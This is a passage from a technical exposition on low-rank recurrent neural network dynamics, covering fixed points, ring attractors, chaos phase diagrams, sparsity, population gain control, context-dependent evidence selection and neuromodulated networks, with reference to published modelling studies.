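In terms of the distance ρ from the origin and the angle θ, the equation for κ becomes

$$\tau\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\rho + \sigma G\rho, \qquad \tau\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega G$$

If σ is below 1, the state spirals into the origin. If σ is above 1, it settles onto a circle where G = 1/σ and keeps going round it at angular frequency ω/σ. For eigenvalues 2 ± 0.8i, the radius is again 1.38 and the frequency is 0.4 radians per time constant, so one turn takes about 15.7τ. Stronger feedback (larger σ) slows the rotation because it moves the circle outwards, where the gain is lower. At σ = 4 with the same ω, the frequency would be 0.2. Beiran and colleagues simulated finite networks with ω = 0.8 and several values of σ, and the measured frequencies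 followed the formula.

Other matrices with the same complex pair of eigenvalues produce a loop that resembles an ellipse. The gain then varies along the loop, but Beiran and colleagues found in simulations that the frequency remains ω/σ. This is because one turn takes 2π/ω on the clock, during which y grows by a factor $e^{2\pi\sigma/\omega}$. The leak must cancel this growth exactly for the loop to close, so one turn takes 2πσ/ω time constants whatever the loop's shape.

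At rank three, a network can have both a real eigenvalue and a complex pair. Beiran and colleagues built one with a real eigenvalue of 1.6 and a pair with real part 1.2. In the mean-field limit, activity that starts exactly in the plane of the pair converges to a limit cycle. But any deviation from the plane grows at a rate of 1.6/1.2 − 1 = 1/3 per time constant, or by a factor of e every three time constants. In simulations with 1,000 units, the randomness of the sampled weights pushed the state out of the plane, and it always ended at one of the two stable points.

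### The ring attractor and its drift

If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, S = λ𝟙, every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. In a rank-two network with λ above 1, every point on a circle is then a fixed point. This circle is a ring attractor, with radius 1.38 for λ = 2. Equal eigenvalues alone do not guarantee a ring, because a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue can have only one eigenvector, and then only one pair of fixed points remains. For S = λ𝟙 at rank R, the circle becomes a sphere in R dimensions.

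A real network of N units never has exactly equal eigenvalues. Suppose that the entries of n have variance 5 and the intended overlap is 2. In a sample of 1,000 units, the overlap of $n^{(1)}$ with $m^{(1)}$ differs from 2 by about 0.09 on average (one standard deviation), and the overlap of $n^{(1)}$ with $m^{(2)}$ differs from zero by about 0.07. The two eigenvalues might therefore be 2.05 and 1.95. The state still approaches the circle quickly, at a rate near 0.75 per time constant, but on the circle it now drifts towards the leading eigenvector:

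$$\tau\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx -\frac{2.05-1.95}{2\cdot 2}\,\sin 2\theta = -0.025\,\sin 2\theta$$

Only two stable points and two saddles remain as fixed points on the ring. The drift is fastest halfway between a stable point and a saddle, at about 1.4 degrees per time constant. The network can hold an angle for a while, but its state eventually drifts to a stable point, so only the half of the ring that contained the angle is retained. The sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so making the drift ten times slower takes a hundred times as many units.

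This estimate includes only the errors in the overlaps. The finite sum also deviates from the Gaussian average in other ways, so the number of fixed points can vary. Beiran and colleagues usually found two stable points on the slow ring in their simulations. The errors can also produce a complex pair of eigenvalues instead of two real ones, and then the state moves slowly around the ring without stopping.

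### Adding random connections

In the full model of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, the random part gχ is independent of m and n and gives each unit an extra input $g\sum_j \chi_{ij}\phi(x_j)$, a sum of many small independent terms. At a fixed point this input is constant in time, and across units it is Gaussian with variance $g^2\langle\phi^2\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote an average over units. For rank one with overlap λ, the fixed points satisfy

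$$\kappa = \lambda\,G(\Delta)\,\kappa, \qquad \Delta = \kappa^2 + g^2\langle\phi^2\rangle$$

The first equation is the same as before. If κ is not zero, it requires G = 1/λ, which fixes the total variance Δ whatever the value of g. For λ = 2, Δ is always 1.91. The random input uses up part of this variance, leaving less for κ. With the erf function, $\langle\phi^2\rangle$ is 0.54 at this variance, so

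$$\kappa^2 = 1.91 - 0.54\,g^2$$

and κ falls from 1.38 at g = 0 to 1.17 at g = 1.

The random part can also make the network chaotic. In a large network, the eigenvalues of gχ fill a disc of radius g around zero, while the low-rank part adds one isolated eigenvalue, an outlier, at λ. The silent state is stable as long as both the disc and the outlier lie to the left of 1. If the outlier crosses 1, activity grows along one direction, close to m, and settles at one of two stable states. If the edge of the disc crosses 1, many random directions become unstable at once, and activity fluctuates irregularly without ever settling.

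At the two structured states many units are partly saturated, which shrinks the disc of eigenvalues. Its radius is $g\sqrt{\langle\phi'^2\rangle}$, and chaos begins when this reaches 1. With the erf function, this happens at $g = (2\lambda^2-1)^{1/4}$. For λ = 2 the threshold is 1.63, compared with 1 in a purely random network. For g between 1 and 1.63, the structured part therefore suppresses chaos that the random part would produce alone.

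Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic map the resulting behaviours in a phase diagram with λ on one axis and g on the other. For the erf function and zero-mean Gaussian vectors, the four regions are:

| Region | Where it lies | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | λ and g both below 1 | Decays to zero |
| Two stable states | λ above 1, g below $(2\lambda^2-1)^{1/4}$ | Constant, with a component along +m or −m |
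| Structured chaos | λ above 1, g between $(2\lambda^2-1)^{1/4}$ and roughly λ | Irregular fluctuations around a mean pattern along +m or −m |
| Unstructured chaos | g above 1 and above roughly λ | Irregular fluctuations around zero |

The last boundary lies where the fluctuations of a purely random network would by themselves lower the gain to 1/λ. It is at g = 1.94 for λ = 2, and it stays between 0.94λ and λ for all larger overlaps. At λ = 2, the network therefore stores a bit in constant activity up to g = 1.63. Between 1.63 and 1.94, every unit's activity fluctuates chaotically, but the network still stores the bit because the sign of κ is preserved in the average over units. Above 1.94, the bit is lost.

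Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used tanh, and in their main diagram m and n overlap because the entries of both have non-zero means. They also analysed the zero-mean case and found qualitatively similar regions. Their simulations of finite networks at an overlap of 2.2 matched the predicted κ as g increased. The evidence is weaker for the chaotic regions than for the constant ones, because they relied on simulations instead of a formal stability analysis to see which chaotic states persist.

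Structured chaos can also include very slow fluctuations, slower than any unit's time constant. Inputs generally reduce chaos because they push units onto the flat parts of tanh, which shrinks the disc of eigenvalues regardless of the angle between the input vector and the connectivity vectors.

### Random connections that correlate with the low-rank part

The phase diagram assumes that m and n are independent of χ. Training usually breaks this assumption, because training adjusts the weights using activity that the random connections have already shaped. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, worked out what changes. The relevant quantities are the overlaps

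$$\theta_k = \frac1N\, n^T (g\chi)^k\, m$$

The number $\theta_0$ is the ordinary overlap. The number $\theta_1$ measures how well n matches the pattern that results when activity along m passes once through the random connections, $\theta_2$ the pattern after two passes, and so on. The outliers λ of the full matrix are the solutions of

$$\lambda = \theta_0 + \frac{\theta_1}{\lambda} + \frac{\theta_2}{\lambda^2} + \dots$$

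that lie outside the disc. If χ is independent of m and n, a single pass scrambles m completely, all the later overlaps are zero, and the only outlier is $\theta_0$. If $\theta_1$ is not zero, the equation becomes quadratic and has two solutions:

$$\lambda = \frac{\theta_0}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\theta_0^2}{4}+\theta_1}$$

For example, $\theta_0 = 3.5$ and $\theta_1 = -3$ give outliers at 2 and 1.5, the same eigenvalues as in the rank-two network above. With $\theta_0 = 4$ and $\theta_1 = -4.64$ they are 2 ± 0.8i, so a rank-one term can produce an oscillation when combined with random connections. Without the random part, the single latent variable only moves along a line and cannot oscillate. The random connections add a second dimension because activity along m drives another pattern, gχm, after a lag. This pattern overlaps negatively with n, which creates delayed negative feedback.

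Correlation doesn't always add outliers. If the overlaps shrink by a constant factor $b$ with each pass, so that $\theta_k = \theta_0 b^k$, summing the series gives a single outlier at $\theta_0 + b$.

With Gaussian vectors, the outliers play the same role as the eigenvalues of S do without a random matrix. Schuessler and colleagues show that at each fixed point away from the origin, the average gain G is exactly 1/λ for one of the real outliers λ above 1. They repeatedly substitute the fixed-point equation into itself, applying Stein's lemma each time, until the series for λ reappears with 1/G in place of λ. The growth rates at a fixed point with outlier $\lambda_i$ also include $\lambda_j/\lambda_i - 1$ for each other outlier $\lambda_j$, so only the pair of fixed points for the largest outlier can be stable.

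They tested this in a network of 1,000 units with g = 0.8 and two outliers above 1. All trajectories converged to the outer pair of fixed points, including those that started near the inner fixed point. In another network, a complex pair of outliers had a larger real part than the one real outlier above 1, and the activity settled into a limit cycle. When they replaced the rank-one term with a rank-two term independent of χ that produced the same outliers, the predicted growth rates were identical. For Gaussian vectors, the stability of the fixed points therefore depends on the outliers and not on how the network produces them.

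Producing many outliers from one outer product is expensive. To place a single outlier, the smallest sufficient $mn^T/N$ has a size (the square root of its summed squared entries) of $\sqrt{\lambda^2-g^2}$, so a stronger random part makes the job easier. For several outliers the size grows roughly as the product

$$g\prod_j \frac{|\lambda_j|}{g}$$

Schuessler and colleagues placed up to nine outliers at 1.5, 1.75, 2 and so on, with g = 0.8 and 1,000 units. The formula gives the structured part a size of about 23 with the first four outliers and 72 with the first five. The random matrix has a size of about 25, so the supposedly small structured part is larger than it when there are five or more outliers.

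A rank-one term also forces all fixed points onto a single curve in state space, since each of them solves $x = g\chi\phi(x) + \kappa m$ for some value of κ. Any two fixed points on the same side of the origin are therefore similar, with a correlation of at least 90% for g up to 0.5. This restriction also applies to echo-state and FORCE networks with one feedback loop, because it doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. The limit of two stable points does, and Schuessler and colleagues point to earlier work on echo-state networks with non-Gaussian rank-one feedback, which found several stable points and again one outlier for each fixed point.

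Some correlations can come from the wiring itself, without training. In *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks*, Shao and Ostojic (2023) start from the kind of statistics that experimenters can measure: the mean and variance of connections between cell types, and the correlation η between the connection from neuron i to neuron j and the one back from j to i. The mean connections form a rank-one matrix with an eigenvalue $\lambda_0$. Reciprocal correlations make $\theta_2$ non-zero, because two passes through the random part can return activity to the neuron where it started. If the variance $g^2/N$ and the correlation η are the same for all pairs, $\theta_2 = \eta g^2\lambda_0$, and keeping terms up to $\theta_2$ gives

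$$\lambda^3 = \lambda_0\lambda^2 + \eta g^2\lambda_0$$

With $\lambda_0 = 0.95$, g = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the outlier moves from 0.95 to about 1.06, which makes the silent state of a tanh network unstable. Shao and Ostojic found that reciprocal connections can add bistability.

The same paper gives a reason to expect Gaussian connectivity vectors in such networks. To a first approximation, each entry of the leading eigenvectors is a mean value plus a weighted sum of N random connection strengths. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian even if the individual strengths are not. In the paper's networks, the means differ between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so the entries follow one Gaussian per cell type. This argument for randomly wired networks does not guarantee Gaussian entries in trained ones, where learning can shape individual entries.

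### Removing most of the connections

A low-rank matrix normally has no zeros, so every unit connects to every other, but cortical neurons connect to only a fraction of their neighbours. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, took rank-one matrices with Gaussian vectors and set a random fraction s of the entries to zero. This makes the matrix full-rank, but its eigenvalues again consist of an outlier and a disc around zero.

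To see why, write the sparse matrix as (1 − s) times the original plus a remainder. The first term has the original structure at reduced strength, so the outlier is $(1-s)\lambda$. The entries of the remainder have mean zero and variance $\sigma^4 s(1-s)/N^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries of m and of n. Treating the remainder like a matrix of independent random numbers gives a disc of radius

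$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

Its entries are not really independent, and the eigenvalues do not fill the disc evenly. But the predicted radius matched the simulated matrices.

In one of their examples, the variance is 16, the overlap is 4 and N is 1,000. The disc is largest when half the connections are deleted, but its radius is then only 0.25. The outlier drops to 1 when three quarters are deleted. In this network, deleting connections mainly weakens the feedback.

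A modeller can make up for that by strengthening the connections that remain. If each unit keeps C connections out of a much larger N, and the weights are scaled up to keep the outlier where it was, the outlier exceeds the radius of the disc roughly when

$$\rho\,\sqrt{C} > 1$$

where ρ is the correlation between the entries of m and n. The size of the network drops out. In the example, ρ is 4/16 = 0.25, so about 16 connections per unit would be enough for the outlier to stay ahead of the disc.

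Once activity sustains itself, the sparse network has the same regions as the phase diagram above, with the disc's radius replacing g. In Herbert and Ostojic's simulations, structured activity changed to unstructured chaos when the disc's radius grew larger than the outlier, close to the dense network's boundary at g ≈ λ.

The equivalence fails when activity depends on an input. Herbert and Ostojic set the overlap of m and n to zero and drove the network through an input vector that overlaps with n. In a dense network, raising g from 0 to 1 left the activity along m unchanged and added activity in other dimensions. In the sparse network, removing connections steadily reduced the activity along m. The activity first occupied more dimensions and then fewer, since a network with very few connections left follows its input.

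A rank-one network of 2,000 units still solved a detection task with 90% of its connections missing. It had to report whether the mean of a noisy signal exceeded a threshold. The network started in the lower of two stable states, and a strong enough signal pushed it to the upper one. By the formulas above, its outlier was at 8 and the radius of its disc was about 1.3.

When they removed connections without changing the vectors, the outlier moved inwards and the network began to respond to signals below the threshold. When they increased the overlap of m and n to keep the outlier at 8, the responses were the same at every level of sparsity they tried. They removed connections at random, so pruning methods in machine learning, which remove selected connections, could affect the outlier differently.

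## Neuron populations and gain control

When all units share one zero-centred distribution, a single average gain G multiplies every coupling between latent variables, so the network has at most two stable points. If the network consists of several populations, each has its own gain, and the couplings can then change with the network's state and inputs.

### Effective couplings

Suppose that population p contains a fraction $\alpha_p$ of the units, and that their connectivity and input values come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Write $\sigma^{(p)}_{ab}$ for the covariance of the entries of vectors a and b within population p. If the m vectors and input vectors are uncorrelated with one another there, the activations in population p are Gaussian with variance

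$$\Delta_p = \sum_s \sigma^{(p)}_{m_s m_s}\,\kappa_s^2 + \sum_s \sigma^{(p)}_{I_s I_s}\, v_s^2$$

Stein's lemma applies within each population, and the average over the network is the weighted sum of the population averages. Beiran and colleagues obtain

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \sum_s E_{rs}\,\kappa_s + \sum_s F_{rs}\, v_s$$

$$E_{rs} = \sum_p \alpha_p\, G(\Delta_p)\,\sigma^{(p)}_{n_r m_s}, \qquad F_{rs} = \sum_p \alpha_p\, G(\Delta_p)\,\sigma^{(p)}_{n_r I_s}$$

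The effective couplings E and F are sums over populations. Each term is a covariance multiplied by the population's gain and weighted by the population's size. The equation is nonlinear because the gains depend on κ and v. A population with a gain near zero contributes little to the sums, so an input that has no covariance with any n vector can still change the couplings by saturating some of the units.

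At κ = 0 with no input, every gain is 1 and E equals the ordinary overlap matrix S. Two networks with the same overlaps therefore behave identically near κ = 0, but they can behave very differently at larger κ if their populations differ. If the entries have non-zero means, each population also contributes its average firing rate times its mean n value.

### Three stable states with one latent variable

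Take a rank-one network with two populations of equal size. In the wide population, the entries of m have variance 10 and covariance −4 with n. In the narrow population, they have variance 0.1 and covariance +4. With the erf function, the effective coupling is

$$E(\kappa) = \frac{-2}{\sqrt{1+5\pi\kappa^2}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+0.05\pi\kappa^2}}$$

Fixed points other than zero require E = 1. The table follows the two contributions as κ grows.

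| κ | Gain, wide | Gain, narrow | E | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stable point |
| 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1 | Unstable point |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 1.37 | κ grows |
| 3.65 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1 | Stable point |

When κ is near zero, the negative feedback from the wide population cancels the positive feedback from the narrow one, so κ decays as fast as in an unconnected network. As κ grows, the wide population saturates first and its negative feedback fades. Once κ passes 0.46, the positive feedback is stronger than the leak, and κ grows until the narrow population also saturates. By symmetry, the same happens for negative κ. The network therefore has three stable points, at 0 and ±3.65, separated by unstable points at ±0.46.

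A single zero-centred population cannot do this at any rank. Its gain only falls as the state moves outwards, so at rank one the product λG can equal 1 at only one distance from the origin. With two populations of opposite sign, E rises and then falls, equalling 1 at two distances. Beiran and colleagues note that further populations, saturating at other distances, can add more stable points.

The construction requires large entries in n. For n to have a covariance of 4 with entries of variance 0.1, its values in that population must have a variance of at least 16/0.1 = 160. Beiran and colleagues used similar parameters, with a variance of 1,020 for n in the narrow population. In their simulations with 1,000 units, the state still converged to one of three stable points.

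### Hopfield networks as a limiting case

Populations can also differ in their means. Beiran and colleagues placed the mean m and n values of six populations at the corners of a hexagon in a rank-two network, which gave six stable points on a ring. With an odd number of populations, there are twice as many stable points as populations, because tanh is an odd function and so every fixed point has a mirror image.

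If the spread around each mean shrinks to zero, every unit in a population has the same connectivity values. This limit includes the Hopfield network. Take two stored patterns $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ of random signs, with n = 2m for each. There are four populations, one for each pair of signs. With tanh, the equations are

$$\tau\dot\kappa_1 = -\kappa_1 + \tanh(\kappa_1+\kappa_2) + \tanh(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)$$

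$$\tau\dot\kappa_2 = -\kappa_2 + \tanh(\kappa_1+\kappa_2) - \tanh(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)$$

Adding and subtracting them gives separate equations for the sum $s = \kappa_1+\kappa_2$ and the difference $d = \kappa_1-\kappa_2$:

$$\tau\dot s = -s + 2\tanh s, \qquad \tau\dot d = -d + 2\tanh d$$

The units whose two signs agree store one bit, and the units whose signs differ store the other. Each group acts as the one-bit memory with stable points at ±1.915. The four combinations of the two bits are the states $\kappa_1 = \pm1.915$ with $\kappa_2 = 0$, and $\kappa_2 = \pm1.915$ with $\kappa_1 = 0$, which are the two stored patterns and their negatives.

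The overlap matrix here is 2 times the identity, apart from small errors from the random signs. A single Gaussian population with exactly this matrix has a ring attractor. The population structure therefore replaces the ring of fixed points with four separate memories without changing any overlap.

With three patterns, the equations no longer separate as neatly. Beiran and colleagues found six stable points when the connections were moderately strong, one for each of the three patterns and their negatives. With much stronger connections, the eight combinations $\pm m^{(1)} \pm m^{(2)} \pm m^{(3)}$ also became stable. These are the spurious mixture states known from Hopfield networks, in which the network recalls a blend of stored patterns instead of a single one.

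### How a context cue selects evidence

Suppose a context-dependent decision-making task has two signals, motion and colour, which enter through vectors $I^{mot}$ and $I^{col}$, and a single latent variable κ accumulates the evidence. With only one population, the two effective couplings are $G\sigma_{n,mot}$ and $G\sigma_{n,col}$. A cue that saturates units lowers both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

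Two populations of equal size are enough to change it. The following steps build such a network.

1. The n values have covariance 2 with the motion input in the motion population and covariance 2 with the colour input in the colour population.
2. The motion cue enters only the colour population, through random entries with variance 63. With the erf function, this lowers the gain there to 0.1. The cue has no covariance with n, so it does not push κ in either direction.
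3. The gain of the motion population stays near 1 while κ and the signals are small. The coupling from motion to κ is then ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, and the coupling from colour is ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.
4. The colour cue does the reverse, because it enters only the motion population.

A tenth of the irrelevant signal still leaks through. A small negative covariance removes it. If n has covariance −0.2 with the motion input in the colour population, and with the colour input in the motion population, the couplings in the motion context become

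$$F_{mot} = \tfrac12\,(1\times 2 - 0.1\times 0.2) = 0.99, \qquad F_{col} = \tfrac12\,(0.1\times 2 - 1\times 0.2) = 0$$

To accumulate evidence, the latent variable also needs a self-coupling of 1. If m and n have covariance 1.82 in both populations, the self-coupling is ½ × (1 + 0.1) × 1.82 = 1 in either context, and κ integrates whichever signal the cue selects. These values hold only for small κ, because a large κ saturates both populations.

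Over the whole network, n has the same overlap of 0.9 with both signals, so the overlaps cannot be used to tell which signal belongs to which context. That depends only on how the covariances and the cue inputs are distributed over the populations.

These populations may not be visible in the activity, so finding no clusters in neurons' responses does not rule out clusters in their connections. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) reviews feed-forward networks that learned the same task from different starting weights. When the output weights started large, training changed mainly those weights, and each unit kept its random mixture of responses to both signals. When the output weights started small, training also reorganised the input weights, and the units split into groups with distinct responses. In both cases, the correlations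 between input and output weights formed separate groups.

### The resampling test

A trained network does not come with labelled populations. In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* (2022), Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues test whether they matter by replacing every unit. Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, describe the procedure:

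1. Train a low-rank network on the task.
2. Treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its entries in m, n and the input vectors.
3. Sort the points into a chosen number of clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, and measure the mean and covariance matrix of each cluster.
4. Draw new units at random from these Gaussians, and test the resulting network on the task without further training.

If the network still works after its connectivity is redrawn from one Gaussian, only the overlaps matter. If it works only with two or more Gaussians, the solution depends on which covariances occur together in the same units. The context-dependent network above would fail with one Gaussian because it would weigh motion and colour equally in both contexts.

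Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) report in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* that Dubreuil and colleagues found that rank one is enough for context-dependent decisions and that networks of higher rank still need several populations for such flexible tasks. The effective couplings explain why only some tasks need several populations. The table gives constructions that suffice for five of the test tasks.

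| Task | Latent variables | Populations | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence integration | 1 | 1 | A self-coupling near 1 accumulates the signal |
| Delayed comparison | 2 | 1 | One variable holds all pulses, the other only recent ones, and the output subtracts them |
| Context-dependent decision-making | 1 | 2 | The cue saturates the population that reads the other signal |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 2 | The second stimulus sets the sign of a coupling from memory to decision |
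| Flip-flop with b channels | b | b | Each population stores one bit |

Integration and comparison require only sums and differences of inputs, which a linear network can compute. A single Gaussian population is nearly linear when κ is small.

The match-to-sample task requires the network to multiply the signs representing the two stimuli. The variable $\kappa_1$ stores the first stimulus, as positive for A and negative for B, and $\kappa_2$ holds the decision. The coupling from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_2$ is negative in one population and positive in the other, so the two cancel when no stimulus is present. Stimulus A saturates the population with the negative coupling, which makes the net coupling positive. Stimulus B saturates the other population, which makes the net coupling negative. After the second stimulus, $\kappa_2$ is therefore positive if the stimuli match and negative if they differ.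 The self-coupling of $\kappa_1$ must be strong enough to keep the second stimulus from overwriting the memory of the first.

In the flip-flop network, each m and n vector is zero outside its own population, so each latent variable has its own gain and acts as an independent one-bit memory. With three channels, the network has 27 fixed points, eight of which are stable. Sussillo and Barak's trained network also had eight stable points, but it had a different set of saddles.

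If a trained network fails the resampling test with one Gaussian, that network relies on populations, but other networks may solve the same task without them. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built a rank-two network with a single population that handles two context-dependent tasks. In the simpler task, stimulus A requires a response ("go") in context A and stimulus B requires none ("no-go"), and in context B these rules swap. Each stimulus drives its own latent variable, which can jump between a lower and an upper stable state. The context cue has a component along the direction shared by that variable's m and n vectors, so it drives the variable directly and shifts the threshold for the jump. The same stimulus therefore crosses the threshold in one context and not in the other.

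The same connections also let the network solve a noisy version with two simultaneous signals, in which it had to respond only if the average strength of the cued signal exceeded 0.5. In both tasks, the network only had to choose whether to respond. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic did not test the version that the monkeys performed, which had two opposite answers in each context.

### Selecting evidence before or after it enters the network

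At rank one, a cue can change only how strongly each signal reaches n. Zhang and colleagues make this exact with the selection vector, which neuroscientists use to describe evidence accumulation along a line attractor. A small push moves the state off the line, and the state then relaxes back to it. The scalar product of the push and the selection vector gives the distance that remains along the line. In terms of the firing rates, the Jacobian of a rank-one network is

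$$M = -\mathbb{1} + \frac1N\,D\,m\,n^T$$

where D is the diagonal matrix of the units' gains. Multiplying by $n^T$ from the left gives a multiple of $n^T$, whatever the gains are. The selection vector therefore always points along n, and the cue can change only the input direction $D\,I$. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 units on a task in which rats hear a stream of clicks and report either the side that most of them came from or whether most were high-pitched, depending on a cue. The networks solved the task, and their selection vectors stayed the same in both contexts.

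At higher rank, a signal can first enter an intermediate latent variable and then pass to the decision variable. Its total effect on the decision is

$$E_{total} = E_{in\to dec} + E_{in\to mid}\,E_{mid\to dec}$$

A cue that changes $E_{mid\to dec}$ selects evidence after it has entered the network, and also changes the selection vector. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three example with 30,000 units in three equal populations. Two of the populations each receive one cue, through a vector with entries of variance 1, which lowers the average tanh gain only to g ≈ 0.61. This weak saturation is enough to switch the coupling on and off because the covariance between the intermediate m vector and the decision n vector is −g in one population and 1 in the other. In the relevant context, these populations have gains g and 1, respectively, so the coupling is $(1-g^2)/3 \approx 0.21$. In the irrelevant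 context, the gains swap and the two terms cancel exactly.

After a single click, the decision variable reaches 63% of its final value within one time constant on the direct route, but only 26% on the route through the intermediate variable. The intermediate variable rises, peaks after one time constant and decays. Zhang and colleagues trained full-rank networks of 128 units and found that those whose connections occupied more dimensions relied more on a changing selection vector (a rank correlation of 0.92). Some units in those networks showed similar delayed peaks.

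The delayed peaks do not reliably show which route a network uses in brain recordings. Zhang and colleagues constructed two networks that use different routes but produce the same activity, so recorded activity alone cannot always distinguish the routes.

### Population gating in the auditory cortex

Barbosa and colleagues looked for gain-controlled populations in recordings from six rats. Each sound combined a noise burst from the left or right speaker with a high- or low-pitched warble from both. In location blocks, the rats had to go left for noise on the left and stay put for noise on the right. In pitch blocks, they had to go right for a low warble and stay put for a high one.

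Barbosa and colleagues trained a rank-one network on a simplified version of the task, with outputs −1, 0 and +1 for left, no-go and right. The input vectors of the two sound features and the readout were random and fixed, and training changed only m, n and the cue inputs. In the resampling test, the network needed at least three populations to match its trained accuracy. Two of them each select one feature, as in the motion and colour example. The third has a negative covariance between m and n, which they found essential for keeping κ at zero on no-go trials. The wide population plays the same role in the network with three stable states.

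Experimenters cannot see covariances or gains in such recordings, but the model links them to firing rates, which can be measured. The cue switches units off by moving them towards saturation before the sound starts, so a population should fire less before the sound in the context where it transmits its feature. This prediction assumes that the cue excites the units it switches off, since a strongly negative input also saturates a tanh unit. Of 130 neurons in the primary auditory cortex, 48 fired less before the sound in location blocks and 36 fired less in pitch blocks. The other 46 showed no significant difference.

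Barbosa and colleagues then measured how well each group separated go from no-go sounds in its preferred context relative to the other context. This ratio was higher than chance for the location group (p = 0.03) and the pitch group (p = 0.004), but not for the remaining, unmodulated neurons. They avoided circularity by sorting the neurons by activity before the sound and testing their activity during it. The evidence for a difference between groups is weaker, because the location group had a clearly higher ratio than the unmodulated neurons, but the difference was not significant for the pitch group.

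The prefrontal cortex showed no reliable gating of this type and encoded only the relevant feature. Barbosa and colleagues therefore built a model of both regions by hand, without training. The connections within each region are rank-one, as are the connections in each direction between them. The prefrontal network stores the context as persistent activity and sends it to the auditory network, where this input saturates one population or the other. The return connections transmit only activity along the auditory m vector, so only the selected feature reaches the prefrontal network.

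In simulations, the two regions communicated along nearly orthogonal directions in the two contexts, even though no connection changed. The model shows that fixed connections can route information flexibly. The recordings do not establish that the prefrontal cortex supplies the cue, and Barbosa and colleagues note that a third region, such as the thalamus, could supply it.

### Scaling the rank-one terms directly

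Saturation is an indirect way to change a coupling. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, change the connections themselves. Their model is loosely based on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter the strength of synapses. A small recurrent network receives the inputs and produces one signal $s_r(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each rank-one term of a larger low-rank network:

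$$J(t) = \frac1N\sum_{r} s_r(t)\; m^{(r)} n^{(r)T}$$

The signal $s_r$ multiplies everything that flows into $\kappa_r$, from every population. A rank-two network with a single population can therefore perform context-dependent selection. If $\kappa_1$ integrates motion and $\kappa_2$ integrates colour, the small network can set $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$ in the motion context and swap the two values in the colour context, while the output is read from $\kappa_1+\kappa_2$ in both contexts.

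In a linear network without input, each latent variable decays at the rate $(1-s_r)/\tau$ if the m and n vectors are chosen so that the latent variables do not interact and each has an overlap of 1 with itself. The small network can therefore lengthen or shorten each memory during a trial by changing $s_r$. Costacurta and colleagues compare this to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used RNN in which learned gates control how much of a stored value is kept at each step.

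For a linear rank-one network with overlap λ, they also work out which signal produces a chosen output f(t). Without a constant offset in the output, it is approximately

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 + \tau\,\frac{f'(t)}{f(t)}\right)$$

With λ = 1, s must stay at 0.8 to produce $e^{-0.2t/\tau}$. In Ger and Barak's network with fixed connections, the overlap itself had to be 0.8. When trained rank-one networks produced a ramp, the signal closely followed the full formula.

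Costacurta and colleagues compared these neuromodulated networks with ordinary low-rank networks that had similar numbers of parameters, on three types of task. In the first, a timing task, the network measures the interval between two cues and, after a third cue, produces a ramp of the same duration. Across ten rank-three networks of each type, the neuromodulated networks had lower errors on the four trained intervals and on shorter and longer ones. When the researchers froze one of the three signals near its starting value, the network could no longer adjust the slope of the ramp.

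The second test measured transfer between tasks. The networks learned to report an angle, the opposite angle, and an angle from memory. The researchers then froze the larger network and retrained only the small one to report the opposite of a remembered angle. It reached high accuracy more consistently than low-rank networks whose input weights were retrained, even though those networks had more weights to adjust.

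The third test required longer memory. The network first received a position, then 25 random integers, and had to output the integer at that position. Here the small network also received feedback from the larger one. Neuromodulated networks solved the task about as well as LSTMs, while low-rank and full-rank networks with fixed connections and the same number of parameters mostly failed.

The main part of each of these networks had at most about 100 units, and Costacurta and colleagues did not compare the networks with brain recordings. *JEDI* (2026) describes a related model in which a second network generates the weights of a low-rank network from a context input, and fits both networks to recorded brain activity.

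## Building a network that follows a chosen flow field

The reduced equation determines the flow field from the connectivity vectors. A modeller who wants particular dynamics must instead find vectors that produce a chosen flow field. Such vectors exist for almost any flow field, and once the m vectors are fixed, finding the n vectors takes only linear algebra.

### The reduced equation as a feed-forward network

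Suppose the network receives a constant input, which gives each unit a fixed offset $b_i$. With τ = 1, the reduced equation is

$$\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + F_r(\kappa), \qquad F_r(\kappa) = \sum_{i=1}^N c^{(r)}_i\,\phi\Big(\sum_l m^{(l)}_i\kappa_l + b_i\Big), \qquad c^{(r)}_i = \frac{n^{(r)}_i}{N}$$

F has the form of a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are the R latent variables. Each of the N hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds its own offset and applies φ. The network's R outputs are weighted sums of the hidden units' activations. The m vectors hold the input weights and the n vectors hold the output weights.

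Several mathematicians proved in 1989 that a feed-forward network of this type, with enough hidden units, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. With one latent variable, this works because a unit with a very large m contributes a step of height 2c at κ = −b/m, and enough small steps make a staircase that follows any curve. The theorem fails only if φ is a polynomial, in which case the network's output is a polynomial of no higher degree than φ, however many units the network has.

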